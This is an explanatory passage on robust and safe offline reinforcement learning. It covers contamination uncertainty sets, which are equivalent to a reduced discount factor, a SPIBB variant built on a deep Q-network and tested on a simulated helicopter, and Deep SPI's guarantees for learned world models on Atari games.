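Model-free methods can't use the exact L1 solvers because those solvers need a stored nominal distribution. One robust model-free method uses a contamination set, in which, with probability R, nature replaces the next state with any state it chooses. The worst replacement is the state with the lowest value, so the learner needs only sampled transitions and an estimate of that value.

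Wang and colleagues show that this model is equivalent to an ordinary MDP with a smaller discount factor. The lowest value contributes the same amount for every action, and the remaining future rewards have weight γ(1 − R). For γ = 0.99 and R = 0.1, the effective discount factor is 0.891. The resulting policy gives less weight to future rewards, but it is not more cautious where the log has few records. The ambiguity set also lies inside an L1 ball with budget 2R, so its guarantee covers fewer models than the ball's.

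Laroche and colleagues combined a model-free version of SPIBB with a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the value of each action, and tested it on a simulated helicopter with continuous positions and speeds. Because exact states never repeat, the algorithm counted nearby records as partial observations. Trained on 10,000 to 30,000 transitions, the ordinary network did worse than the baseline on average, while the SPIBB version did better. With a threshold of at least 8, the SPIBB version also did better than the baseline in the worst 10 percent of runs. The tabular safety theorem does not cover these approximate counts or the network's errors.

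In *Deep SPI*, Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke (2025) extend the theory to learned world models, neural networks that predict transitions and rewards. They prove that the policy improves steadily if each update stays close enough to the current policy, and they relate the quality of the learned representation to the prediction errors. On 57 Atari games, their algorithm matched or exceeded strong standard methods, including PPO, a widely used policy gradient algorithm. Their method needs no L1 solver, but it collects new experience with each new policy. The hospital or retailer that has only a log of past decisions may be unable to do this safely.
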